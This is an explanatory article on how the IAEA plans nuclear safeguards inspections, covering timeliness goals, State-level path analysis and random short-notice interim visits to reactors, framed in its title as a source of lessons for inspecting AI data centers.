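# How the IAEA chooses facilities for random and short-notice inspections, and what this suggests for AI data centers

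## What the IAEA inspects and how visits were scheduled before random selection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and verifies that States do not use nuclear material and facilities for weapons. Its verification measures, called safeguards, consist largely of accounting. A State declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where. Inspectors then visit the reactors, plants and stores, count and measure the material, check seals and camera records, and compare the results with the declaration.

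Most inspections rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 1970. Each party without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all nuclear material in the State's peaceful activities under IAEA verification. The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The five nuclear-weapon States under the treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such duty, but they have signed voluntary offer agreements, under which the State offers a list of facilities and the IAEA selects some to safeguard.

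### What inspectors look for, and where

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes two ways a State can break a comprehensive safeguards agreement at a declared site. Diversion is the removal of declared material from peaceful activities, whether for weapons or for purposes unknown. Because the definition includes unknown purposes, inspectors do not have to prove where missing material went. Misuse is the use of a declared facility for undeclared production or processing, such as irradiating undeclared uranium targets in a reactor to make plutonium. The IAEA also has to look for nuclear material and activities that a State never declared, a task that received much less attention before the 1990s.

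How a State might divert or misuse depends on the kind of facility:

- A power reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium, so a plant that receives only low-enriched fuel still discharges material that a weapons programme could use.
- A spent-fuel store matters because that plutonium accumulates there, locked in used fuel until someone separates it chemically.
- A fuel fabrication plant handles uranium as powder and pellets, which nobody can simply count, and small thefts could hide inside the measurement error.
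- An enrichment plant raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, and the centrifuges that make reactor fuel at 5% or less could also make the highly enriched uranium (20% and above) that suits a weapon.

Reactor fuel is easy to account for because it comes in assemblies, large bundles of rods that an inspector can count in the fresh-fuel store, in the reactor and in the cooling pond. Fabrication and enrichment plants process material in bulk, so the operator's records always differ somewhat from the measured stock. The IAEA calls this difference material unaccounted for.

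### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

To plan inspections, the IAEA needs to know how much missing material matters and how soon it must detect the loss. The significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It allows for processing losses and is not a critical mass. The timeliness goal is the time within which the IAEA aims to detect the abrupt diversion of a significant quantity. It is based roughly on the conversion time, an estimate of how long a State would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's glossary, and the timeliness goals come from its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards*, a 2014 paper for its Board of Governors.

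| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide or other compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

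The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the State already has every plant it would need, has tested the processes, and has built and assembled the non-nuclear parts of the device. For spent fuel, this means assuming that the State has a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, ready to use. The three-month goal therefore depends on whether a State has a secret reprocessing plant, and for a long time the IAEA had no good way to find out.

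A rough calculation shows that book-keeping alone could not reliably reveal the loss of one significant quantity, 75 kg of uranium-235, from a large bulk plant. The IAEA expects a uranium fabrication plant to balance its nuclear material accounts with an uncertainty of about 0.3%. A plant that processes 1,000 tonnes of uranium a year at 4% enrichment handles 40 tonnes of uranium-235, and 0.3% of that is 120 kg.

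From 1988 to 1995 the IAEA worked these ideas into the Safeguards Criteria, a set of rules for how often and how closely inspectors should check each type of facility. The Criteria set low (20%), medium (50%) and high (90%) levels of detection probability, the chance that the checks reveal a diversion if one has happened. The level depended on the purpose of the inspection and on the material, with higher levels for material closest to weapon use.

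The levels translate directly into work. Take a store of 100 containers, and suppose that a State would have to empty ten of them to obtain a significant quantity. An inspector who opens three at random has a 27% chance of finding at least one empty container, so three are enough for the low level. The medium level takes seven containers and the high level twenty. (This assumes that the inspector never mistakes an empty container for a full one. Real measurements sometimes miss a defect, and the true probability is then lower.)

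### The calendar

A facility's main scheduled inspection is the physical inventory verification, which normally takes place once a year and checks its whole declared stock of nuclear material. The operator first lists all the material on site. Inspectors then check the list against the material by counting items, reading serial numbers and measuring the radiation from a sample of the items. At a light water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, this is easiest during the refuelling shutdown, when the reactor vessel is open and the fuel inside is accessible.

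One inspection a year is enough for low-enriched uranium, whose timeliness goal is a year. Spent fuel has a goal of three months, so inspectors had to return between inventories for checks called interim inventory verification. Facilities with separated plutonium needed a check about every month.

An IAEA (1985) booklet on safeguards at fuel-cycle facilities gives an example of a year's inspections at a light water reactor. The example predates the Criteria but already followed the timeliness goals. Three visits to open, carry out and close the inventory verification took 7 to 11 person-days. Three interim visits, timed to meet the timeliness goal for spent fuel, took another 4 to 6. Much of their purpose was to service the surveillance cameras over the reactor hall and the cooling pond. Inspectors made extra visits if the operator loaded spent fuel for shipment.

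The example's 11 to 17 person-days a year is modest for a single reactor, since INFCIRC/153 allows up to 50 person-days of routine inspection. But the IAEA had about 115 light water power reactors under safeguards at the time. If each had followed the example, they would have required 690 visits and roughly 1,300 to 2,000 person-days a year. These totals exclude travel, because a person-day counts only a day on which an inspector has access to the site.

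The Criteria also applied equally to every State, regardless of what it was technically able to do with diverted material. A country with many ordinary reactors therefore received many visits to low-priority sites, and the burden kept rising. The IAEA told its Board that over the five years to 2014, nuclear material under safeguards grew by 14%, and 136 more facilities and other locations came under safeguards.

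### Notice, and the right to come without it

The other problem was how much warning operators received. Paragraph 83 of INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to announce its routine inspections. The minimum notice is 24 hours for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and for sealed stores that contain either. It is one week for everything else, including power reactors and the fabrication and enrichment plants that make their fuel. The notice must name the inspectors, the facilities they will visit and the period of the visit.

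Paragraph 84 contains an exception. As "a supplementary measure" the IAEA "may carry out without advance notification a portion of the routine inspections", and it is to do so "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". The model agreement thus provided for both surprise and chance in 1972. It doesn't say how large the portion may be. It does attach conditions:

- The IAEA must take into account the operating programme that the State has sent it.
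- Whenever practicable, it must periodically tell the State its general programme of announced and unannounced inspections, including the general periods in which it expects to make them.
- It must make every effort to minimise practical difficulties for the operator.

The right to make unannounced inspections is therefore limited. A State may know that surprise visits are likely in a certain part of the year, but not on which day. The agreement also limits inspectors on all routine visits, announced or not, to strategic points, which are places in each facility that the State and the IAEA have agreed on beforehand.

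When the IAEA did not use paragraph 84, an operator could predict most of the year's inspections without inside information. The timing of the inventory verification depended on the operator's shutdown schedule. Interim visits followed about three months apart, and a letter arrived at least a week before each.

It is less clear how much this helped a State that wanted to cheat. If a spent fuel assembly were taken from a cooling pond, it would still be missing at the next visit, and the camera record would show a cask big enough to carry it. Predictable inspections every three months therefore meet the timeliness goal for simple theft of spent fuel. They are weaker against violations that a State can undo before inspectors arrive. In one concealment method that the IAEA has long listed, a State diverts material from one facility and borrows the same kind of material from another during the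 inspection, so that inspectors count the borrowed material twice. The 1985 booklet's answer was to inspect the facilities simultaneously, which works but requires several teams at once.

Misuse can be even harder to catch on a known date, because an operator might stop the undeclared activity and remove the traces before inspectors arrive. At a fabrication plant, material can arrive, pass through and leave between two visits without an inspector seeing it. In each of these cases, the violator depends on knowing when inspectors will come, and random dates prevent this without adding visits.

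### From the additional protocol to integrated safeguards

In the early 1990s, the discovery of undeclared nuclear activities in Iraq, and then the case of North Korea, showed that a State could open its declared facilities to inspection while doing nuclear work elsewhere. Visits to declared sites would have missed this work however well they were scheduled. The IAEA responded in 1993 with a programme, called 93+2, to improve its ability to verify that a State's declaration was complete as well as correct. During the programme, the IAEA concluded that it already had the legal authority to make unannounced inspections at the strategic points of declared facilities. Wider powers needed new consent from States, and in May 1997 the Board of Governors approved a model agreement for granting them, the additional protocol.

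A State that accepts an additional protocol also declares things such as uranium mines and buildings on nuclear sites that contain no nuclear material. It also grants "complementary access", which lets inspectors visit places outside the routine system, normally at 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site for an inspection, they can ask to see any other place on that site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. Under the protocol, the IAEA may not verify this additional information "mechanistically or systematically", so complementary access was selective from the start.

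The added information lets the IAEA reach a conclusion that the older agreements did not support. Each year it assesses everything it knows about each State that has both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in force. If it finds no indication of diversion, of undeclared production at declared facilities, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country, it can conclude that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA first drew this "broader conclusion" in 1999.

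The broader conclusion affects how often the IAEA needs to inspect. The three-month goal for spent fuel is based on conversion times that pessimistically assume the State has a hidden reprocessing plant ready to run. That is much less likely if the IAEA has looked for undeclared activities across the whole State and found no sign of any. Stolen spent fuel would then be of little use until the State had built such a plant, and building it would give the IAEA another chance to detect the effort. Quarterly visits to every reactor then become hard to justify.

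Between 1999 and 2001 the IAEA developed this reasoning into a conceptual framework for integrated safeguards, the optimized combination of measures that it applies once it has drawn the broader conclusion for a State. It presented the framework to the Board in 2002. The framework started from the Criteria and adjusted them for the broader conclusion, so the IAEA could check certain facilities less than the Criteria would otherwise have required. The Criteria still governed inspections in full in States without that conclusion.

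The broader conclusion rests on the absence of indications of undeclared nuclear material or activities, and the IAEA itself says that it cannot provide absolute assurance. A State that hid a reprocessing plant well enough to obtain the conclusion would get fewer visits to its spent fuel, where they would matter most. This is a reason to keep some inspections even in States with a clean record and to avoid fixed dates, since fewer visits on a predictable schedule leave longer gaps that the operator can foresee.

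The IAEA moved in that direction as it introduced integrated safeguards State by State, through internal documents called State-level approaches. It had done so for 53 States by August 2014. By then it was also regularly using the surprise inspections of paragraph 84. It reported arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 States, three of which had voluntary offer agreements, and short-notice schemes at 46 facilities in 13 States.

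## How the annual plan sets the number of inspections for each State and facility

The IAEA's State-level concept, so named since 2004, is to plan inspections for all of a country's nuclear activities together, rather than facility by facility as it did under the Safeguards Criteria. By 2014 the IAEA had State-level approaches, which apply this concept, in place for 53 countries, and it has since revised how it writes them. For each country, a small group of IAEA staff called the State evaluation group works out how that country could obtain material for a weapon. The group decides how likely the IAEA should be to notice, and chooses the inspections and other checks that would achieve that likelihood. It then schedules a calendar year of this work in an annual implementation plan.

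Most locations receive few visits. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the IAEA's safeguards statement for 2025, counts almost 3,000 field verifications that year across more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. That averages about two per location, but the IAEA concentrates its visits on plants and stores whose material is closest to weapon use.

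The main public accounts of the method are three IAEA documents. *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (GOV/2013/38, 2013) set out the concept, and the *Supplementary Document* (GOV/2014/41, 2014) answered the objections that followed. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (GC(69)/18, 2025) describes a revised procedure that the IAEA finalised in 2024. None of them gives the planned number of visits for any State, because State-level approaches and annual plans are internal documents.

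### From the agreement to a list of paths

Planning starts with what the IAEA has to verify, which depends on the type of agreement. For every State with a comprehensive safeguards agreement there are three generic objectives:

- to detect diversion of declared material at declared sites;
- to detect undeclared production or processing at declared sites;
- to detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the State.

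These are the same for Japan, which has a large nuclear industry, as for Ghana, which has a research reactor. To make them specific to a State, the evaluation group carries out an acquisition path analysis. The analysis lists the technically plausible ways the State could acquire material suitable for a weapon and breaks each one into steps. It does not cover building the weapon.

The IAEA illustrates this in GOV/2014/41 with a path from spent fuel to separated plutonium. A State might have power reactors and a research reactor with a hot cell, a shielded room where operators handle highly radioactive items by remote control. It could take spent fuel assemblies from a power reactor, dissolve the fuel in the hot cell to extract the plutonium, and convert the plutonium to metal at a secret site. It would need about two assemblies from a pressurised water reactor for one significant quantity,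 since each holds roughly 4 to 5 kg of plutonium after use.

Each step falls under a different generic objective. Taking the assemblies is diversion of declared material, using the hot cell is misuse of a declared facility, and the conversion is an undeclared activity. If the State had only a power reactor and no hot cell, the analysis would instead assume that it reprocessed the fuel at an undeclared plant. Inspectors would then have no declared site where they could look for the second step.

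The IAEA used path analysis before the State-level concept existed, to write the Safeguards Criteria in the 1980s. The Criteria listed only the resulting activities, not the objectives behind them. According to the IAEA, this led inspectors to concentrate on completing the activities rather than attaining the objectives.

The analysis deliberately excludes any judgement about whether a State intends to follow a path. Two States with the same reactors, laboratories and industry should therefore have the same paths, however much other governments trust them. A peaceful country with a large nuclear industry will have more and shorter paths than a hostile country with almost no nuclear equipment. The IAEA can defend this approach to all its members because it rests on capability. But the approach leaves out some evidence that an intelligence service would consider highly relevant, such as a leader's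 public interest in nuclear weapons.

### Estimating how long a path would take

Under the 2024 procedure, the evaluation group next estimates how long the State would need to complete each path. The estimate has two parts:

- For undeclared steps, experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the IAEA define a model secret facility, with standard times for processing one significant quantity. They also specified the industrial base, equipment and knowledge that a State would need to build and run such a plant.
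- For misuse of declared sites, the estimate depends on the technical features of the site. For a hot cell, these would presumably include how much spent fuel it can handle.

The IAEA sorts the paths into near-term (two years or less), medium-term (two to five years) and long-term (five years or more). It then sets a path coverage goal for each one, which specifies how strong its ability to detect activity along that path should be. Goals are higher for short paths and for paths that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing. The 2025 report describes this ranking but not the numerical goals.

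This is a large change from the Criteria, which set the same three-month goal for spent fuel in every State. Under the new procedure, the imagined State with a hot cell could have a near-term path, while a State with the same power reactors but no reprocessing experience could have a medium-term or long-term path. The second State's spent fuel would then justify less inspection.

The time estimate is probably the least certain input, because it concerns plants that may not exist and how quickly engineers could build them in secret. If a State has published no research on reprocessing, analysts may conclude that it would need years to learn, but the State may have kept its research secret. Analysts who have followed a country for a long time may also carry old assumptions from one assessment to the next.

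GOV/2014/41 says that evaluation groups use structured methods to minimise bias. In 2019 the IAEA began a project to make path analysis more consistent between States, which led to the standard times. These should reduce differences between analysts, and the IAEA reports that the new procedure gives consistent and reproducible results. Those results could still be inaccurate, because a standard time that is too long would lead the IAEA to underestimate the danger in every State.

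The three broad classes limit the effect of small errors in the estimated time. If a path would actually take three years, an estimate that is six months off doesn't change its class. Small errors matter near a boundary, because an estimate of 23 months makes a path near-term and one of 25 months makes it medium-term, and the two classes can lead to different levels of inspection.

### From technical objectives to visits

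For each step on a path, the IAEA sets the technical objective of detecting that step. The table lists the objectives and measures for the spent-fuel path, from the IAEA's example.

| Step on the path | Technical objective | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Remove spent fuel from a declared reactor | Detect diversion of spent fuel assemblies | Checking the material accounts; inspections |
| Separate plutonium in the research reactor's hot cell | Detect undeclared reprocessing there | Checking that the facility matches its declared design; inspections |
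| Convert the plutonium to metal | Detect undeclared conversion anywhere in the State | Evaluating open-source information; complementary access, if the State has an additional protocol |

The IAEA then ranks the objectives. According to GOV/2014/41, an objective gets higher priority if the State is technically able to follow the path, if the step involves material close to weapon use, or if the objective covers several paths. The IAEA also considers how effectively it can detect the step. It would be able to detect diversion of spent fuel effectively, because assemblies are large, countable and under camera surveillance.

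Under the revised procedure, each technical objective also gets a performance target, and the targets together have to meet the coverage goal for the path. The IAEA does not set out the formula in its 2025 report, but a simplified calculation shows how targets can be traded against each other. Suppose that the checks on the three steps detect a violation with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance of detecting at least one step is then:

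1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)

With a 50% chance of detecting the diversion and a 20% chance of detecting each of the two other steps, the chance of detecting at least one step on the path is 68%. If better monitoring raises the chance of detecting the reprocessing to 50%, the IAEA can lower its target for the diversion to 20% and keep the overall chance at 68%. In the earlier example of a store with 100 containers, lowering the target from 50% to 20% reduced the number of containers to open from seven to three.

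This calculation assumes that the checks are independent, but they may not be. A State that is skilled at hiding reprocessing may also be skilled at hiding diversion, and a wrong assessment of the State could weaken several checks at once. Either would make the true chance of detection lower than the formula gives.

The evaluation group uses the targets to set how many inspections a facility receives in a year (frequency) and how much the inspectors do on each one (intensity). Where possible, the State-level approach lists more than one measure for each objective so that the IAEA can compare their costs. For instance, to detect undeclared reprocessing, the IAEA might take environmental samples at research institutes or study the State's scientific publications.

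The group also looks for ways to combine visits. If the research reactor is near one of the power reactors, inspectors can check the spent fuel and the hot cell on one trip. How often inspectors visit a facility therefore depends partly on what else is nearby, and a facility may receive a visit that its own material would not have justified.

Safeguards agreements require the IAEA to keep the number, intensity, duration and timing of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, and they cap the total effort at each facility. The IAEA says that for certain types of facility the cap is often much higher than the effort it needs, so the targets and the budget usually matter more than the cap.

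After the evaluation group drafts an approach, several levels of senior management and a departmental committee review it. The deputy director general in charge of safeguards then approves it.

### The plan for one year

The State-level approach is meant to last several years, and the annual implementation plan applies it to a particular year. To plan the year, the IAEA needs to know what the State's facilities will be doing. At the beginning of the year, the State should send it an operating programme with the dates of inventory-taking, refuelling and any maintenance that would affect inspections.

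A plan for the imagined State might include an inventory verification at each power reactor around its refuelling shutdown, some random interim inspections between refuellings, and a visit to check the hot cell against its declared design. Staff in Vienna would review satellite images, scientific papers and trade records for signs of undeclared reprocessing or conversion. They would also reassess the State's ability to develop the technology, at intervals that depend on the performance targets.

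After the activities take place, the IAEA evaluates whether they were the right ones for the objectives in the approach, whether inspectors carried out all of them, and whether each achieved the planned level of detection. If murky water in a cooling pond prevented inspectors from identifying enough assemblies, for example, the inspection would count as done but would not have met its objective, and the IAEA might schedule another.

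The IAEA also changes the plan during the year when it finds an anomaly. GOV/2014/41 gives the examples of a satellite image showing a building that is missing from the State's declared site map, and an environmental sample that does not fit the declared activities. The IAEA first asks the State for an explanation. If the explanation doesn't resolve the anomaly, the IAEA can increase its activities within the limits of its agreement with the State. A State's conduct can therefore lead to more visits, even though path analysis does not consider its intentions.

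The results feed into the IAEA's yearly conclusion about the State and its next plan.

### The six State-specific factors

Throughout this process, the IAEA considers six facts about the State, which it calls State-specific factors. GOV/2014/41 describes the list as exhaustive and says which steps each factor influences.

| Factor | Examples | Steps it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Type of agreement and latest safeguards conclusion | Whether the State has an additional protocol and the broader conclusion | Setting objectives; identifying measures; planning, carrying out and evaluating activities |
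| Nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities | Reactors, material flows, research, ability to build enrichment or reprocessing plants | Path analysis; setting and ranking technical objectives |
| Technical capabilities of the national or regional accounting authority | Its own inspections, measurement equipment and data quality | Carrying out activities; evaluating results |
| IAEA's ability to use certain measures in the State | Remote monitoring, unannounced inspections, mailbox declarations | Identifying measures; frequency and intensity in the annual plan |
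| Cooperation between the State and the IAEA | Complete and timely reports, inspector access, visas | Focus, frequency and intensity in the annual plan; carrying out activities |
| IAEA's experience in the State | Power cuts, local security, unresolved anomalies | Identifying measures; frequency and intensity in the annual plan; carrying out and evaluating activities |

The fuel cycle mostly determines which paths exist, and the other factors mainly affect how the IAEA covers those paths and what that costs. If an operator cannot send mailbox declarations (time-stamped electronic records that it cannot withdraw), the IAEA must use another measure, which may require more visits. If the national authority has good equipment and reliable data, it and the IAEA can inspect jointly.

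Some of the factors favour States with good administration. The IAEA says that a State which consistently meets its reporting requirements may receive fewer activities, both in the field and at headquarters. This gives governments a reason to report on time. But a well-organised State that intended to cheat would benefit too, so the IAEA cannot safely treat good paperwork as evidence of compliance.

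### What the broader conclusion changes

The first factor has a particularly large effect. The IAEA explained in 2013 that each annual plan for a State without the broader conclusion must include activities for every technical objective on every plausible path. Effort at declared facilities still depends mainly on the Criteria, and the IAEA expected that effort to stay about the same from year to year in States that also lack an additional protocol.

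For a State with the broader conclusion, each year's plan can address selected objectives on selected paths. The IAEA bases the amount of inspection on the priority of each objective and no longer on the Criteria, but it must still cover the lower-priority objectives appropriately. On the spent-fuel path, for example, it might focus more on the reactors one year and on possible undeclared reprocessing another year.

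GOV/2013/38 says that effort in the field was generally lower under these newer approaches than under the first integrated safeguards approaches, which had already reduced it. It gives no percentage, and no single figure would fit every State.

The most recent revision changed the totals much less. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied its refined method to 45 States with the broader conclusion. It expected the average yearly number of field activities to stay the same or fall for almost all of them, while a few needed a limited increase. The IAEA noted that this fitted its need to stay within existing resources. It is therefore hard to tell how much the detection targets determined the inspection effort and how much the available effort influenced the targets.

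The refined method covers only those 45 States. Other States with the broader conclusion still had older approaches. The IAEA drew that conclusion for 75 States for 2025, according to Sada El-Balad. It is still adapting the method for States without the broader conclusion.

The distribution of money in 2014 gives a rough idea of the difference the conclusion makes. These are the figures that the IAEA gave its Board:

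| Group of States in 2014 | Share of nuclear material under safeguards | Share of safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|
| 53 States under integrated safeguards | 75% | About 50% |
| 54 States with an additional protocol but without the broader conclusion | About 2% | About 8% |
| 55 States with only a comprehensive agreement | 2% | More than 20% |

Per unit of material, the 55 States with only a comprehensive agreement cost at least 15 times as much as the 53 under integrated safeguards. This comparison overstates the effect of the conclusion, because the 55 included Iran, where the IAEA was conducting an unusually large amount of verification. Large quantities of material are also cheaper to inspect per tonne, because a visit to a full cooling pond takes little more travel than a visit to a small one.

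Many States receive few inspections or none. By June 2025, 99 States with little or no nuclear material had a small quantities protocol, which suspends much of the normal inspection system. Thirteen of them still had an older version in force, which also suspended the IAEA's right to carry out verification activities under their safeguards agreements. The IAEA says it can no longer draw any safeguards conclusion for States with this older text. This was the case for 11 States for 2025.

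### The dispute over objectivity and discrimination

The uniform rules of the Criteria let governments compare how the IAEA treated similar facilities in different countries, but tailored approaches made this much harder. In September 2012 the General Conference, the annual meeting of all IAEA member States, asked the director general to explain how the State-level concept had originated and developed.

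Several States questioned GOV/2013/38 when the Board discussed it in September 2013. The IAEA's papers do not name them, but Russia was the most prominent critic. The objections concerned whether the IAEA was giving itself new powers, whether political views could enter its decisions through the State-specific factors, and how it would use information from third parties, which can include other governments. States also wanted to know how the State-level concept applied to countries without comprehensive safeguards agreements, because GOV/2013/38 had not covered them.

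The IAEA grouped the questions into eight areas and invited comments from all its members. It received 18 written responses and held six technical meetings between January and July 2014. GOV/2014/41, published that August, gave these main answers:

- **Legal powers.** The concept creates no new rights or duties, and the IAEA can use only the measures in a State's existing agreement and protocol.
- **Objectivity.** The six factors rest on facts and "do not include political or other extraneous considerations", a phrase from GOV/2013/38 that the IAEA repeated in substance.
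- **Discrimination.** The IAEA will follow the same procedures for all States with the same type of agreement, and does not aim to shift inspections from one group of States to another.
- **Outside information.** The overwhelming majority of information will still come from States and from the IAEA's own activities. The IAEA will review all other information, including information from third parties, and ask the State for clarification where appropriate.
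- **Coverage.** The concept will apply to all States with safeguards agreements, including the five nuclear-weapon States, within the scope of each agreement.

These answers define non-discrimination as equal treatment under the same procedure, which does not guarantee equal numbers of inspections. The definition is reasonable, since States with different capabilities need different amounts of checking. The 2025 report similarly says that coverage goals allow the IAEA to "differentiate between States without discrimination".

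Critics can still object that no State can confirm this for itself. The IAEA discusses the relevant parts of a State's approach with that State, but the State cannot compare them with a neighbour's approach. Some factors also leave room for judgement. Records show whether a report was late, but it is harder to establish objectively whether a government has been "responsive" to a question. The IAEA decides internally whether third-party information is good enough to use. Internal committees review all approaches, which should catch obvious inconsistencies, but the reviewers work for the IAEA too.

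There is also a strong case for some secrecy, because publishing every State's paths and targets would reveal which steps the IAEA is least likely to detect. A compromise is to publish the method and keep the results confidential, and the IAEA has moved in that direction. It explained the revised procedure to 25 members of the Board and other interested States before applying it more widely. Russia was among the countries whose experts helped to define the standard times for secret facilities.

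By 2024 the General Conference was welcoming the clarifications in GOV/2014/41 in its yearly safeguards resolution. This suggests the dispute had eased, though the resolution does not show that every member was satisfied.

### Choosing facilities in the nuclear-weapon States

The IAEA plans differently for the five nuclear-weapon States because their voluntary offer agreements don't require it to cover every facility, and it couldn't afford to. The United States, for example, has offered all its nuclear facilities except those with direct national security significance. The IAEA may select whole facilities or only parts of them from a State's list.

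The IAEA has a single generic objective in the five nuclear-weapon States, which is to detect any withdrawal of material from a selected facility that breaches the State's agreement. This differs from the purpose of inspections elsewhere because these States openly have nuclear weapons and their agreements allow them to withdraw material from safeguards under certain conditions.

The IAEA plans its work using diversion path analysis, which covers only the selected facility, not the whole State. For an enrichment plant, the IAEA lists four possible paths: undeclared removal of the natural uranium fed into the plant, the enriched product, the depleted waste, or material from the enrichment process. Each path becomes a technical objective. The State-level approach for a nuclear-weapon State consists of these facility plans.

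The IAEA can base the number of visits to a facility on a documented analysis, but this planning begins only once it has selected the facility. GOV/2014/41 does not explain how the IAEA chooses one facility over hundreds of others, and it gives no figures for how many facilities each of the five States has offered or how many are under inspection.

The history of the offers partly explains why such inspections exist. During the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, States without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would burden their civil industries but not those of their competitors in nuclear-weapon States. The United States and the United Kingdom responded by offering to accept safeguards on their own civil facilities. Inspecting even a few facilities shows that the nuclear-weapon States accept inspections in principle, although it does little to equalise the burden.

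The IAEA also gains information that helps it assess other countries. Nuclear-weapon States report their exports to other countries and their joint research with them, and the IAEA can compare these reports with what those countries declare. For example, a reported shipment of equipment to the imagined State with the hot cell could change the estimate of how quickly that State could separate plutonium. Most of this benefit comes from the reports, not from inspecting the selected facilities.

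The refined method does not yet cover these agreements. The IAEA said in 2025 that it would assess whether to apply the method to them after adapting it for the remaining States with comprehensive agreements.

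## Random interim inspections at reactors and spent-fuel stores

In a State with the broader conclusion, the IAEA no longer has to visit every reactor every three months to check the spent fuel. It keeps the yearly physical inventory verification but replaces the fixed visits in between with fewer random interim inspections, choosing the place or the date by lot. An operator may go a year or longer without a random inspection but cannot rule out one in the coming week.

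The idea is older than the broader conclusion. Sanborn and Lu's survey from about 1997, *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, traces it to the early 1980s, when the number of facilities was growing and the IAEA's inspection budget was not. In 1984 Gruemm suggested in the IAEA's *Bulletin* that inspectors could visit a random selection of a State's reactors. Petit argued in 1987 that the IAEA would have to double the amount of material it safeguarded per inspector-day, and that it had no hope of doing so while it inspected all similar facilities the same way.

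In 1984, IAEA consultants supported further tests of random selection. When they met again in 1991, they accepted the technical basis but worried about how to keep inspection plans confidential, how random inspections would affect inspectors' morale, and what to report about a facility that nobody had visited.

### How the draw works

The IAEA first groups facilities that pose a similar problem. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019), the IAEA introduced integrated safeguards there in 2004 for research reactors, spent-fuel stores and light water reactors that use only uranium fuel, and in 2005 for light water reactors that also use mixed oxide fuel. The regulator doesn't explain the order, but the timeliness goals give a reason to treat the two kinds of light water reactor separately. Fresh mixed oxide fuel contains unirradiated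 plutonium, which has a goal of one month, so a random draw designed around the three-month goal for spent fuel would leave it unchecked for too long.

The IAEA then decides how many inspections the group needs. Each visit takes a fixed amount of effort for travel and setting up instruments, so visiting every facility leaves less effort for the checks themselves. In a 1988 study that Sanborn and Lu review, Markin found that when this fixed effort exists, visiting only a random selection of facilities can raise the chance of detection for the same total effort, while visiting all of them and varying the effort at random does not.

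The earlier example of a store with 100 containers, ten of them emptied, shows why. An inspector who opens three containers has a 27% chance of finding an empty one. Opening twenty raises the chance to about 90%, so if the IAEA makes that larger inspection with a 30% probability each quarter, the chance of finding an empty container in any one quarter is again 27%. Opening three containers every quarter takes four trips and 12 openings a year. The random scheme averages 1.2 trips and 24 openings, so it is cheaper whenever a trip costs more than opening four or five containers.

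The IAEA's published accounts of its method do not give the real quota for any group of reactors.

After the draw, the IAEA notifies the national authority, which alerts the operator. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (2014) gives the usual notice as one week for a routine inspection and typically less than 48 or 24 hours, as agreed with the State beforehand, for an inspection scheduled at random on short notice. Paragraph 83 of INFCIRC/153 entitles a power reactor to a week's notice, so to give less the IAEA needs either such an agreement or the exception for unannounced inspections in paragraph 84. The length of notice matters for some violations. For example, an operator that had lent fresh fuel to another plant might be able to bring it back within a week, but probably not within a few hours.

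On arrival, inspectors ask for the facility's general ledger, an up-to-date list of the items on site, and the documents behind any changes. The newest changes may be missing, because some operators' accounting systems update only overnight. Inspectors compare these records with the State's reports and examine a random sample of the listed items. They can check spent fuel in a cooling pond without lifting it out by using a Cerenkov viewing device, which shows the faint glow the fuel gives off under water. They also check seals and service cameras. At a research reactor they may read the operating log and the records of irradiated targets, which might show signs of undeclared plutonium production.

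A reactor that is not drawn gets no interim visit, but the IAEA still has the State's accounting reports, the data from seals and cameras, and the next inventory verification. Under the Safeguards Criteria, the IAEA judged its work facility by facility, so an unvisited reactor could look like a missed goal on paper even though it had faced the same chance of inspection as the others. Markin likewise noticed in 1988 that a change could improve detection but break the rules for measuring it. The State-level concept has probably eased this problem, since the IAEA can now count the chance of a visit at every reactor towards its conclusion about the whole State.

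### What a random schedule gains

Random inspections can follow quite different designs. Suppose that a State has twelve similar reactors:

- The IAEA could visit every reactor once on a random date, which makes twelve visits a year. Each operator knows that a visit is coming but not when. Once it is over, the operator knows that the rest of the year is free.
- It could draw three of the twelve reactors for one visit each. This takes a quarter of the visits, and no operator knows in advance whether the draw includes its reactor. But the government sees every visit. If the third one happens in May, it knows that no more will follow until January.
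- It could give every reactor a one-in-sixteen chance of a visit each quarter, whatever happened before. This also averages three visits a year, and past visits say nothing about future ones. The drawback is an uneven workload, with perhaps one visit in some years and five or six in others.

The weakness of a fixed yearly quota is serious because the suspected violator in safeguards is the State, not an operator acting alone. The IAEA can reduce this weakness by keeping the quota secret, putting visited reactors back into the pool, or holding some inspections in reserve.

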